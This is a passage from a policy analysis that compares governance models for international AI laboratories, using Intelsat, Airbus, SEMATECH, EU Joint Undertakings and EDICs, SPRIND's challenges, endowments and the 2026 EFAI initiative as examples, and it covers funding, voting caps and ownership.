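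The rules on inventions bear more directly on trade secrets. Contractors normally had to disclose any invention that came directly from work the members had paid for, though this rule did not cover rocket technology. Every member, and any firm in its territory, could then use the invention royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system. If a contractor had built inventions it already owned into the work, the committee was to seek "fair and reasonable terms" for their use, but only as far as members needed them to use the new inventions.

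An AI consortium could make the same distinction. All members would get the new training methods they had paid for, while each company would keep ownership of its existing code and grant only a limited licence to it. These rules would be harder to enforce than they were for satellites, because an engineer who learns how a rival prepares its training data can use the idea at their own company, and the rival may never find out.

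### A cap on the largest member

The permanent agreements that replaced the temporary 1964 ones in 1973 reduced American control. The main text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), matched each member's investment share to its percentage of all use of the satellites, subject to a small minimum. The companion Operating Agreement, in the version from the Macao Government Printing Bureau, measured use by the charges a member owed over the previous six months and reset the shares every March. A member that used the system more had to invest more and got a larger share of the organisation in return.

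Votes on the Board of Governors followed investment shares, with two limits. Only use for international traffic and a few similar services counted toward votes, so a country could not gain votes through ordinary domestic calls. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors divided any excess equally.

Suppose five members contribute compute to an AI laboratory and vote in proportion to their contributions. The largest supplies 72%, the American share of recent AI compute. Under a 40% cap on any member's share of the vote, it loses 32 percentage points and each of the other four gains eight.

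| Member | Share of compute, and votes without a cap | Votes with a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 18 |
| C | 8 | 16 |
| D | 6 | 14 |
| E | 4 | 12 |

Without the cap, A wins every vote, even if decisions need a two-thirds majority. With the cap and a simple majority, A needs one partner, and the other four can outvote it by 60 to 40. With the cap and a two-thirds majority, A needs at least two partners, and D and E would not be enough, since the three would have only 66 votes. But the other four cannot pass anything without A either, so A loses control but keeps a veto.

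Intelsat's board could get round that veto. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route by itself, but to be sure of blocking the second it needed three other governors to vote with it.

The cap might lead A to leave and build its own laboratory, because A pays for 72% of the compute and gets 40% of the votes, while E triples its voting power without paying more. Forethought's account suggests that the United States accepted such terms for satellites because it wanted to control the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. A government or company that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to agree.

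Companies could also get round a cap on each member's votes. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each joined and contributed in proportion to the chips they own, they would together have about 71% of the votes, though probably none would reach 40%. A consortium that wanted to limit American control would have to cap the combined vote of all members from one country. Even that would not help if companies from several countries shared an interest in opposing the governments.

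### Why Intelsat became a private company

Intelsat was successful for a long time, and its satellites covered every continent by 1969. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Intelsat was the only wholesale provider of certain global satellite services, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Then private satellite operators and undersea fibre-optic cables began to take its business.

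Intelsat's new competitors complained that, as an intergovernmental organisation, it had legal immunity and often paid no tax. CERN has much the same privileges, but it does not sell anything in competition with private firms. An AI consortium that sold access to its models would face the same complaint. Intelsat's own leaders found decisions among governments too slow for a changing market. Forethought adds that Intelsat could not charge different customers different prices. When competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones too, and the rich members lost interest in paying for the system.

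Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would privatise, and in 2000 Congress passed a law calling for it. In July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to a company registered in Bermuda, and the signatories received shares in proportion to their stakes. *Communication Breakdown?*, a law article on the privatisation, describes the process as largely complete by April 2005, when American regulators approved a further transaction.

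A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to ensure that the company still served poor and remote countries. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) sets terms of reference for a review of its future, which include finding ways to ensure that the company provides ITSO's minimum funding. So 25 years after the sale, ITSO still depends on money from the company it supervises. Founders of an AI consortium who expect to sell it one day could avoid this by giving the public side its own income from the start.

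### Intelsat as a model for AI

The usual models for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are CERN and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In a 2025 essay, the research organisation Forethought adds Intelsat. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can match the best human experts in nearly all economically valuable mental work. AGI would have mainly commercial uses and great strategic importance, like communications satellites, whereas CERN does pure science. Forethought claims only that Intelsat shows one workable way to set up such a project, not that the project is desirable or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two.

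According to the essay, the United States could have built the satellites alone. It had a large technical lead, and Comsat raised $200 million from investors before the negotiations ended. The US government chose to work with partners because it wanted a system that developing countries would welcome, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T that would mostly have served rich countries. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. The government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which are easier for poor countries to use, and it got them through Intelsat. Forethought hopes that the owners of an AI consortium could likewise favour safe and useful applications over others.

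For company ownership, the most important difference between Intelsat and an AI body is who holds the technology. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on rockets. From 1965 it refused to launch communications satellites that competed with Intelsat, so a private rival could not get into orbit from the United States. Governments have no such control over AI, because companies own most of the chips and build the models. Intelsat is good evidence that states will accept weighted votes and let a company represent the largest member, but weaker evidence that the leading companies would join a project they did not need.

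*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also acknowledges that the military uses of AGI would make governments less willing to share it, and suggests giving a small group of founders full access and a wider group less. A reader who commented on the essay on an online forum doubted that this would be enough. The reader thought it might be hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading if a project had many partners, and that this could be a sufficient reason not to start one.

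Forethought's follow-up note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes specific equity shares based on the precedent, though its author calls it work in progress. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding states would together hold 15%. All countries that stopped training their own frontier models would share another 10%. Companies, individuals and other states could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The project would hire one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models.

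Companies could earn a return under this plan, but only states would vote. Forethought proposes this restriction to make the project more legitimate and more attractive to governments. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding states. The second condition could be essential, because if companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the American 52% would be just over two thirds of the remaining votes, enough to meet the first condition alone.

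### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a laboratory for frontier models that would be a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. The allies would include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC, ASML (which makes the machines for producing advanced chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield rules out Chinese membership because of the risk of espionage.

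The money would come from governments, the companies and large investors. Belfield expects the data centres for the largest training runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, if spending keeps rising as it did up to 2024. Intelsat's founders, by comparison, planned for about $2 billion in today's money. The partnership would start with a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of chips, since other buyers would already have ordered the current one. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster and a new model every one or two years. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for such large clusters.

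The partnership would produce frontier models and share them in one of two ways. Users in member countries could use a model through a central API, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant shipping uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it.

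Partners would get much less control than in Intelsat. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, equal votes and a mixture of equal and weighted votes, and concludes that each could cause deadlock or allow the United States to be outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide and consult the others. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs, companies do the work, and a country's tier determines its access to technology and its place in the queue. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

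Allies and companies could still object or leave. That threat would be strongest before they had paid, because the clusters would be in the United States under American security, and a partner that left would presumably leave its investment behind. Allies have some leverage because the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Belfield doubts they could credibly build a rival project while the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

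Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one, ranking it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an arms race, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are one author's judgements, and the high rankings for legitimacy and resistance to misuse depend on allies having real influence over decisions, which the proposed structure does little to guarantee.

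In its later stages, the partnership might get priority or even exclusive access to the most advanced chips, and private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield recognises that this could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. Competition authorities exist to prevent that kind of outcome, so governments would have to authorise it by law. The partnership would be under less pressure to cut corners, as Belfield says, but customers and researchers would have no alternative if it made bad choices.

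### An Airbus for AI

Public AI, a network that campaigns for publicly owned AI, wants a consortium that could compete with the American companies. Its policy brief *An Airbus for AI* (2025), by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, proposes an international, public-private laboratory for Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and others. The laboratory would build frontier models on open infrastructure and treat them as a public good. Part of the money would presumably come from what these governments already spend on separate national AI projects, which Public AI considers badly coordinated.

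The announcement states aims but no budget, shareholdings or voting rules, so much depends on what the founders would copy from Airbus. France and West Germany set up Airbus as a consortium in 1970 because none of Europe's aircraft makers could match Boeing alone. The partners were existing manufacturers, and Spanish and British firms joined over the next decade. Each partner owned a share and built part of the aircraft. The wings, for example, came from Britain. Governments lent money for new models and were repaid from sales, and these loans led to a long trade dispute with the United States.

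Public AI points out that Airbus is now the largest aerospace manufacturer in the world. But Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, more than 30 years after its founding and two years after it became a single company. Aircraft models sell for decades, which gave a late entrant time to catch up, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year.

The other difficulty is finding partners. Airbus's founders already had factories and engineers who had built airliners, but few firms outside the United States and China have trained a frontier model, and European companies run very few of the cloud regions with AI chips. Some firms could contribute hardware or data centres. The chipmaker AMD and the German cloud company Schwarz Digits, for example, would do so as founding partners of a proposed European laboratory. But AMD is American, so a consortium for "the rest of the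 world" that wants to depend less on the United States may still need an American company.

An Airbus for AI might still be useful even if it overtook no competitors. Forethought's 2026 note lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that allies could use to get better terms from Washington. The project would have to be far enough along for Washington to take the threat seriously.

### What rival firms will share

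SEMATECH, an American chip consortium, is the best-known test of whether competing technology firms will do research together. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, founded it in 1987, when Japanese chipmakers were taking their markets. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the members and half from the US Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so the largest firms paid a smaller share of their sales.

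SEMATECH's members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. They soon found they didn't want to show each other how they made chips, because they competed on their methods. The consortium then shifted most of its effort to working with the firms that supplied their equipment. Better machines helped every chipmaker without requiring any of them to reveal its methods. People call such research "pre-competitive", meaning that its results help all the firms in an industry before they compete on products.

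American chipmakers regained their lead in the early 1990s, but SEMATECH was just one of several possible causes, along with a trade agreement with Japan and the growth of the microprocessor market. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million. They took this as a sign that the firms were sharing results and no longer duplicating each other's work. The cut also suggested that the public subsidy had not increased total research. Members kept SEMATECH going after federal funding ended in 1996, which suggests they found it worthwhile.

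If AI firms behaved the same way, they would share work on data-centre equipment, security, and methods for testing models, but keep their training methods to themselves. Such a consortium could do a good deal of safety research, but it would be a poor way to build a frontier model. Governments that paid half the cost would also need to check that companies were not using the joint laboratory to replace safety research they would have paid for anyway.

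Limiting the work to pre-competitive research helps with competition law too. A 1984 American law reduced the legal risk for firms that register joint research ventures, and EU law exempts some research agreements between competitors. Neither would protect companies that used a joint laboratory to fix prices or agree to delay products. Even an agreement among rivals to hold back a dangerous model could look a lot like an agreement to restrict supply, so companies would probably want explicit government permission before discussing one.

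On their own, the leading AI companies have chosen to share much less than the chipmakers did in SEMATECH. The closest they have to a company-only consortium in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports on testing and securing advanced models, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about certain threats and weaknesses. It has no joint laboratory and trains no models. Its fund for outside safety researchers started with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, while SEMATECH's members paid about $100 million every year.

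Companies have a further reason to hold back because safety research can embarrass them. If a joint laboratory finds that one member's model helps people to make weapons or hides its mistakes, that member will want to delay publication. A cap on votes would not help much, because every company knows that the next finding could be about its own model, and they may all vote against publication. It would be better to take the decision away from shareholders, much as CERN forbids its staff to take instructions from governments. An independent scientific director could publish safety findings after giving the company a fixed period to repair the fault. Companies might accept such a rule if it also bound their main rivals, but any developer that stayed out of the consortium could keep its own results private.

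## The case for public money through existing agencies, without a new treaty

If public agencies pay for a laboratory and no company holds a stake, there are no shareholders who can vote to delay findings that would embarrass them. Supporters also expect a publicly funded body to start sooner than the alternatives. Governments already have research agencies, budgets and purchasing rules, so they do not have to negotiate a treaty, wait for parliaments to ratify it, or persuade rival firms to invest together.

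Recent cases support the claim about speed. In 2026 the EU chose a consortium to train a large AI model four months after announcing the competition. Germany's innovation agency had ten AI teams at work less than eight months after launching its programme. But both schemes supported private companies that have shareholders or will need them. The most detailed plan for a laboratory under public control has not yet been carried out.

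### The legal tools

Governments can use several existing arrangements, which leave them with different amounts of control.

The most elaborate option is the Joint Undertaking, an EU body with its own budget, staff and legal identity. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create one to carry out research programmes. The Commission proposes a regulation, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopts it. National parliaments do not need to ratify the regulation. The EU, governments and companies can all be members and contribute funding. Member states can also form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a newer type of EU legal entity for shared digital projects.

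A simpler method is a competition in which the winner gets money or computer time. An agency can also buy research through "pre-commercial procurement", hiring several teams to work on the same problem and dropping the weaker ones after each stage. In the United States, a cooperative agreement, unlike an ordinary grant, lets an agency stay closely involved in the work of a research centre it funds.

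### A European laboratory with ARPA's methods

In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint for a European laboratory. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would come from the EU and member countries, and some from companies.

The research methods come from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that funded the forerunner of the internet. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had recommended the same model in a report on Europe's economy. An ARPA-style agency hires a small number of programme directors, gives each a hard problem and a budget, and lets them decide whom to fund. Programmes end after five to seven years, and most may fail. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a success rate of around 10% would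 be enough if the successes were large.

Under the blueprint, a new programme director would have three months to work with a panel of independent experts on a plan that set out a strategy, a budget, measures of success and review dates. If the laboratory's leaders approved the plan, they would also give it a security level. Universities and companies across Europe could work on less sensitive programmes, while an in-house team at a central site would do nearly all the sensitive work. This would partly satisfy demands for fair return, because many countries could host research without breaking up the central team. At least a quarter of the spending on compute and staff would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

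The blueprint also has rules for sharing model weights, which CERN never needed. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. When a model was too dangerous to publish, vetted firms could license its weights in return for funding research. The laboratory would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and let customers query those models.

Under the Centre for Future Generations blueprint, member countries would have final control through a Member Representative Board. Each country would have one political representative on the board, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve important decisions about scaling up or releasing models, but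 stay out of daily management. Companies could advise but not vote. The blueprint puts politicians rather than scientists on this board on the grounds that governments would otherwise exert their influence less openly.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The **Mission Alignment Board** would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its findings. It would also draft a plan for tightening the rules as models became more capable.
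- The **Scaling and Deployment Board** would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release, and would check that the laboratory followed its own safety and security framework.

Neither could overrule the member countries. If governments wanted to release a model the experts considered dangerous, the experts could object, partly in public, but could not stop the release.

Membership would have tiers. Full members would vote and take part in sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to research with lower security requirements. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A country like India or Brazil could probably get partial membership at most.

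### What a Joint Undertaking can and cannot do

The Centre for Future Generations commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal forms of six existing bodies, including CERN and the European Research Council. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, which can take public and private money, sell products, set its own pay and admit countries outside the EU. The blueprint rejects a CERN-style treaty mainly because it would take too long.

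Companies can be members of a Joint Undertaking and have seats on its board, so the founding regulation would have to exclude them to keep them from sharing control. Under the blueprint, some companies would also pay for particular programmes in exchange for part of the rights to the results, so the laboratory would still have to bargain with them.

Members from outside the EU would be less secure than they are at CERN. They would usually take part through an association agreement with the EU's research programmes, and the EU has used these agreements as leverage in other disputes. The United Kingdom was outside Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2023, during a dispute over Northern Ireland. Switzerland lost full access in 2021 after it ended talks on a wider agreement with the EU. Both countries kept their votes at CERN throughout. If the laboratory had existed then, it might have had to exclude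 two of its three proposed founders from outside the European Economic Area.

The main working example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 12 supercomputers it has procured, including JUPITER in Germany, and 19 "AI Factories", which help small companies use the machines. Researchers, public bodies and businesses anywhere in Europe can apply for computing time. A Council regulation in 2026 extended its mandate to AI gigafactories and quantum technology, so governments can give such a body new work without creating another one.

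The Centre for Future Generations points out that EuroHPC was operating in 2018, ten months after the Commission proposed it. However, the Commission ran it until it became autonomous in September 2020. EuroHPC has also struggled to hire. The Centre's blueprint quotes the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36, and had missed its target. The blueprint attributes this to restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and confusion over who was responsible for what. A new body could write better rules, but an AI laboratory would also need to compete for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world.

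### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the European Commission offered time on EuroHPC's machines as the prize in a competition. The competition, described in the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), was for a general-purpose model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year.

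The Frontier AI Grand Challenge was far from funding a public laboratory. A private-sector organisation had to lead each bid, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, and applicants needed experience with models of over 100 billion parameters. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* adds that the industrial partners had to be established in the EU and under EU control. British, Swiss and Canadian firms therefore could not lead a bid.

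The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. It must produce an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that the consortium includes Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation and can use its own private cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips as well as public machines.

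The consortium has not yet released its model. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the model's planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its release date as 2027. On 20 October Domyn released a much smaller model of 4 billion parameters, which it had trained on the EU's Leonardo supercomputer. This shows that the company can use the public machines, but it is little evidence of whether it can match the leading laboratories. Parameter counts are also a weak guide to performance, since the call encouraged designs in which only part of the model works on each query.

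Earlier EU projects have produced small but working models. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes a previous competition that gave winners 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters on a public supercomputer. They then had to release it for non-commercial use or publish their findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released an open 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* presents a 9-billion-parameter model and a training run for one with 32 billion, both from an EU-funded consortium. These projects publish more about their methods than the large companies do and serve languages those companies may neglect, but they do not aim to build the strongest model in the world.

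The Grand Challenge also shows why critics complain of repackaged money. The prize was time on supercomputers that European governments had already bought or ordered, so awarding it left less time for other users. Larger announcements also rely on existing money. When the Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025, with a headline figure of €200 billion, it said its own first contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The Centre for Future Generations likewise suggests redirecting money from the EU's current budget to its proposed laboratory. Moving money is often the only way to start quickly and may be a good use of the funds, but it does not increase Europe's research capacity by the amount announced.

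Choosing a single winner also leaves the strategy with no fallback if EUROPA fails, as aicentral notes in *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter commentary. The Commission could reply that dividing the 2.5% among several teams would have left each with too little, which is probably right for a model of this size.

### SPRIND's ten teams

SPRIND, a German government agency for "breakthrough innovation", has spread its funding more widely. In July it announced that ten teams would take part in its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge (SPRIND, 2026). Three are from Germany, two each from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy.

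Each team had to propose a tenfold improvement in at least one important respect, such as energy use or the amount of data a system needs. SPRIND does not want copies of existing models. Jano Costard, who runs its challenges, argues that a team which repeats what the leading laboratories did five years ago will end up five years behind. The funding comes in stages, with dates set out in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026):

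| Stage | Planned end | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A jury decides after each stage which teams continue, and a team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million. In late November 2026, SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* page still showed all ten teams in the first stage, two of them in "stealth mode", and gave no results.

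SPRIND takes no shares, and the teams own what they make. Under SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026), the agency can ask for a non-exclusive right to use the results for its own purposes. If a team fails to commercialise its results, SPRIND can require it to license them to others on fair terms, a right that lasts for three years after the agreement ends. The FAQ also mentions a right to demand ownership free of charge in that case. These rules protect the public if results go unused, but they give SPRIND little say over a team that succeeds.

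SPRIND plans to help each of the three finalists raise €1 billion from public and private investors. Its own contribution would then be less than 3% of each laboratory's money. The programme is a way to start private AI companies in Europe, and its backers want European investors to hold majority stakes in them. It keeps research free of shareholders for the first two years at most, and for less time if teams follow its advice to seek private investment during the challenge.

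Foreign buyers may also acquire the companies. Teams must have their headquarters in the EU, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom or Israel to take part. They may transfer ownership of their results unless public interest or security concerns prevent it, and the new owner must accept the same obligations. Governments can use investment-screening laws to block some takeovers. But SPRIND has no shares, so it cannot vote against a sale, and most of its rights are to use or license results, not to keep researchers in Europe.

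This has already happened to Aleph Alpha, which Germany once saw as its AI champion and which the Canadian firm Cohere bought in April 2026. aicentral argues that such outcomes are likely because private investors need to sell at a profit. A Canadian buyer is less of a problem for an alliance of middle powers than for a purely European project, since the Centre for Future Generations would invite Canada, among other countries, to help found its laboratory.

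EUROPA also has foreign money in it. Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект* reports that Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi and the American bank BNY, though Domyn has not disclosed details of its financing. The EU has some protection, because a later buyer could take the company and its staff but could not withdraw model weights Domyn had already published.

National agencies can also work together without a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI to design AI chips* that Germany's SPRIND and NADI, a new Dutch agency, have launched a joint challenge to cut the design time for AI chips from years to weeks. Two agencies with similar mandates can agree on one project fairly easily. Running a permanent laboratory this way would be much harder, since each government could drop out when the project ended.

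### When the funder changes its mind

A publicly funded body can lose its money or its purpose when one government changes. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the government's standards agency, to test advanced models and develop guidance on their risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included evaluating foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The centre still tested models for cyber and biological risks, so much of the technical work survived. But its job was now partly to defend American companies against the rules of foreign governments that had worked with the institute.

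Congress did not have to vote. At CERN, by contrast, two thirds of all members must support a new research programme. The United Kingdom also changed its AI Safety Institute by ministerial decision, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropping bias and freedom of speech from its work.

A Joint Undertaking would be harder to redirect, because the Commission would have to propose a new regulation and the Council would have to adopt it. EuroHPC's founding regulation runs until 2033. Its funding is less secure, because the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and the current one ends in 2027. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that its proposed €35 billion would pay for only the first round of programmes. AI chips last about four years on average, so the laboratory would need another large payment soon after it opened.

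### Stanford's plan and the endowment

An American proposal from before these changes shows what governments might do about the problem. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, written by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues for Stanford HAI in May 2022, worked out the details. The institute would sit at an American university and do technical research and research on how to govern AI. The United States would pay to set it up and would choose the first foreign members from among "like-minded" countries. These members would contribute according to their means and help set broad priorities, while independent academics chose the projects.

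Congress did not create the institute. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three ways to fund it is still useful.

| Model | How it works | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research centre | An agency funds a university or non-profit and stays involved | National AI Research Institutes, up to $4 million a year each | Quick to set up and open to foreign partners | Small budgets |
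| Federally funded research and development centre | A university, non-profit or company runs it under a long-term government contract | SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford, $1.73 billion over five years | Large and stable funding | Slow to set up, with limits on foreigners' access to government data |
| Binational organisation | Two governments pay equally into an endowment and appoint equal numbers to its board | US-Israel Binational Science Foundation | Can run on investment income | Research costs may outgrow the income |

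Zhang and colleagues preferred a cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science. They considered it the most flexible option, quicker to set up than a federally funded centre and easier for the government to oversee than an endowment. They thought the institute might later become a federally funded centre. Either arrangement would have left it dependent on the US government. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for the following year, and Congress rejected most of the cut. Foreign members of the institute would have had no say in either decision.

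For longer-term stability, Zhang and colleagues also urged founding members to consider an endowment, a sum the institute would invest to fund itself from the income. This would protect researchers from their funder, because a minister who disliked their findings could not cancel next year's grant. The white paper treats the loss of government control as a disadvantage, since a government could then influence the institute only through conditions on further payments. That loss of control is the main attraction for researchers who study risks that governments or companies would prefer to ignore. The protection would be incomplete, because governments would still appoint the board unless the founding agreement gave that power to someone else.

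The Binational Science Foundation has worked this way since the 1970s and spends 95% of its annual budget on research grants. But nobody has added to its endowment since 1984, and the foundation calls rising research costs its greatest challenge. Research costs have risen much faster in AI than in most sciences.

An endowment is realistic only for a fairly small body. If it can spend 4% of its capital each year, a safety institute with a $10 million annual budget, roughly what Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, would need an endowment of $250 million. At the same rate, the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, which would spend €10 billion to €12 billion a year at first, would need at least €250 billion. Even if governments paid for the data centres separately, covering the remaining costs would require an endowment of about €40 billion to €80 billion.

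## The case for mixing the forms: the European Future AI Initiative

Seven European governments think one body can combine all three forms. At a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a plan for a non-profit research laboratory. States would own the laboratory, and companies would supply much of its money and equipment. Its legal basis would be an existing EU law, so no parliament would have to ratify a treaty.

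In the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders say they want to pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and requires too much computing power and engineering for universities. They also argue that no European country or company could assemble enough computing power, capital, data and talent by itself.

### Two layers

Under the initiative, one organisation would hold the public compute and another would do the research. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that the states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) to pool their computing capacity with capacity available at EU level. The EDIC would be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which would run the laboratory, hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computer time.

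Governments would therefore own the laboratory without managing it. A shareholder normally appoints a company's board, while managers hire staff and sign contracts. Leaving hiring to managers could help with recruitment, which has been a problem for EuroHPC. But a shareholder can usually replace the board too, so the laboratory's freedom will depend on the powers the company's articles give the EDIC.

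### What an EDIC is

EU member states use European Digital Infrastructure Consortia (EDICs) to run digital projects too large for any one of them. The European Parliament and the Council created this legal form in a 2022 decision. At least three member states must apply to the Commission together, with draft statutes and a technical description of the project. If the Commission is satisfied, it sets up the EDIC by its own decision, after a vote by a committee of national representatives.

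An assembly of members adopts the EDIC's budget and appoints its director. The 2022 decision leaves most voting rules to each EDIC's statutes, so EFAI's founders could choose equal or weighted votes. If they weighted votes by computer time, Germany, Italy and Finland would probably do well, because they host three of Europe's largest public supercomputers. Some rules are the same for every EDIC:

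- Member states that contribute money or resources can vote, and those that contribute nothing can only observe.
- Other member states can join later on fair and reasonable terms.
- Countries outside the EU, international organisations and companies can take part if the statutes allow it. The member states must together keep a majority of the votes, however much the others pay.
- The Commission attends without a vote, but can veto decisions about activities funded by EU programmes that it manages directly.

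An EDIC guarantees its member states a majority of the votes, unlike Intelsat, where the largest investor began with 61%. Even if a company paid most of an EDIC's costs, the states could still outvote it.

The Commission also says that EDICs are quick to set up, but its *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) shows that some have been slow. The Commission founded an EDIC for language technology in February 2024, which was fully operational 11 months later. Another, for digital models of cities, was founded the same day but had no director until November 2025. Nine states drafted an application for a genome EDIC in June 2023. Three years later, the Commission had not yet set it up but hoped to do so by the end of 2026. EDICs don't require ratification, but governments still have to negotiate their terms.

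EFAI's founders want to start operations in the second quarter of 2027, which gives them less than seven months. The Commission's June list of EDICs in preparation included none for frontier AI, although the Commission has since promised to speed up approval. The founders do have some experience with EDICs. France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands already belong to one for open-source software and other shared digital tools, and Finland is an observer.

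If the EDIC is late, the laboratory might open with only the companies' contributions. The companies would then be its sole suppliers while its new leaders chose the first projects.

### The money and the computer time

The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion, but only part of that is a commitment.

| Element | Terms announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private contributions | €800 million over five years | Partners have committed the total, but nobody has published each firm's share or the amount in cash |
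| Public compute | 100 million GPU hours a year for five years | States plan to provide it, but have not said which machines or how much from each country |
| EDIC | Pools public compute and owns the laboratory | States are preparing it, and the Commission must approve it |
| Laboratory company | Non-profit, with the EDIC as shareholder | Founders still have to set it up and choose its leaders |
| Start of operations | Second quarter of 2027 | Target |

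The private partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Their €800 million would come to €160 million a year if spread evenly. The total includes computer time and engineering help as well as money, and the value of these non-cash contributions is hard to check. For example, AMD could count computer time at the price it charges customers, even if providing it costs much less.

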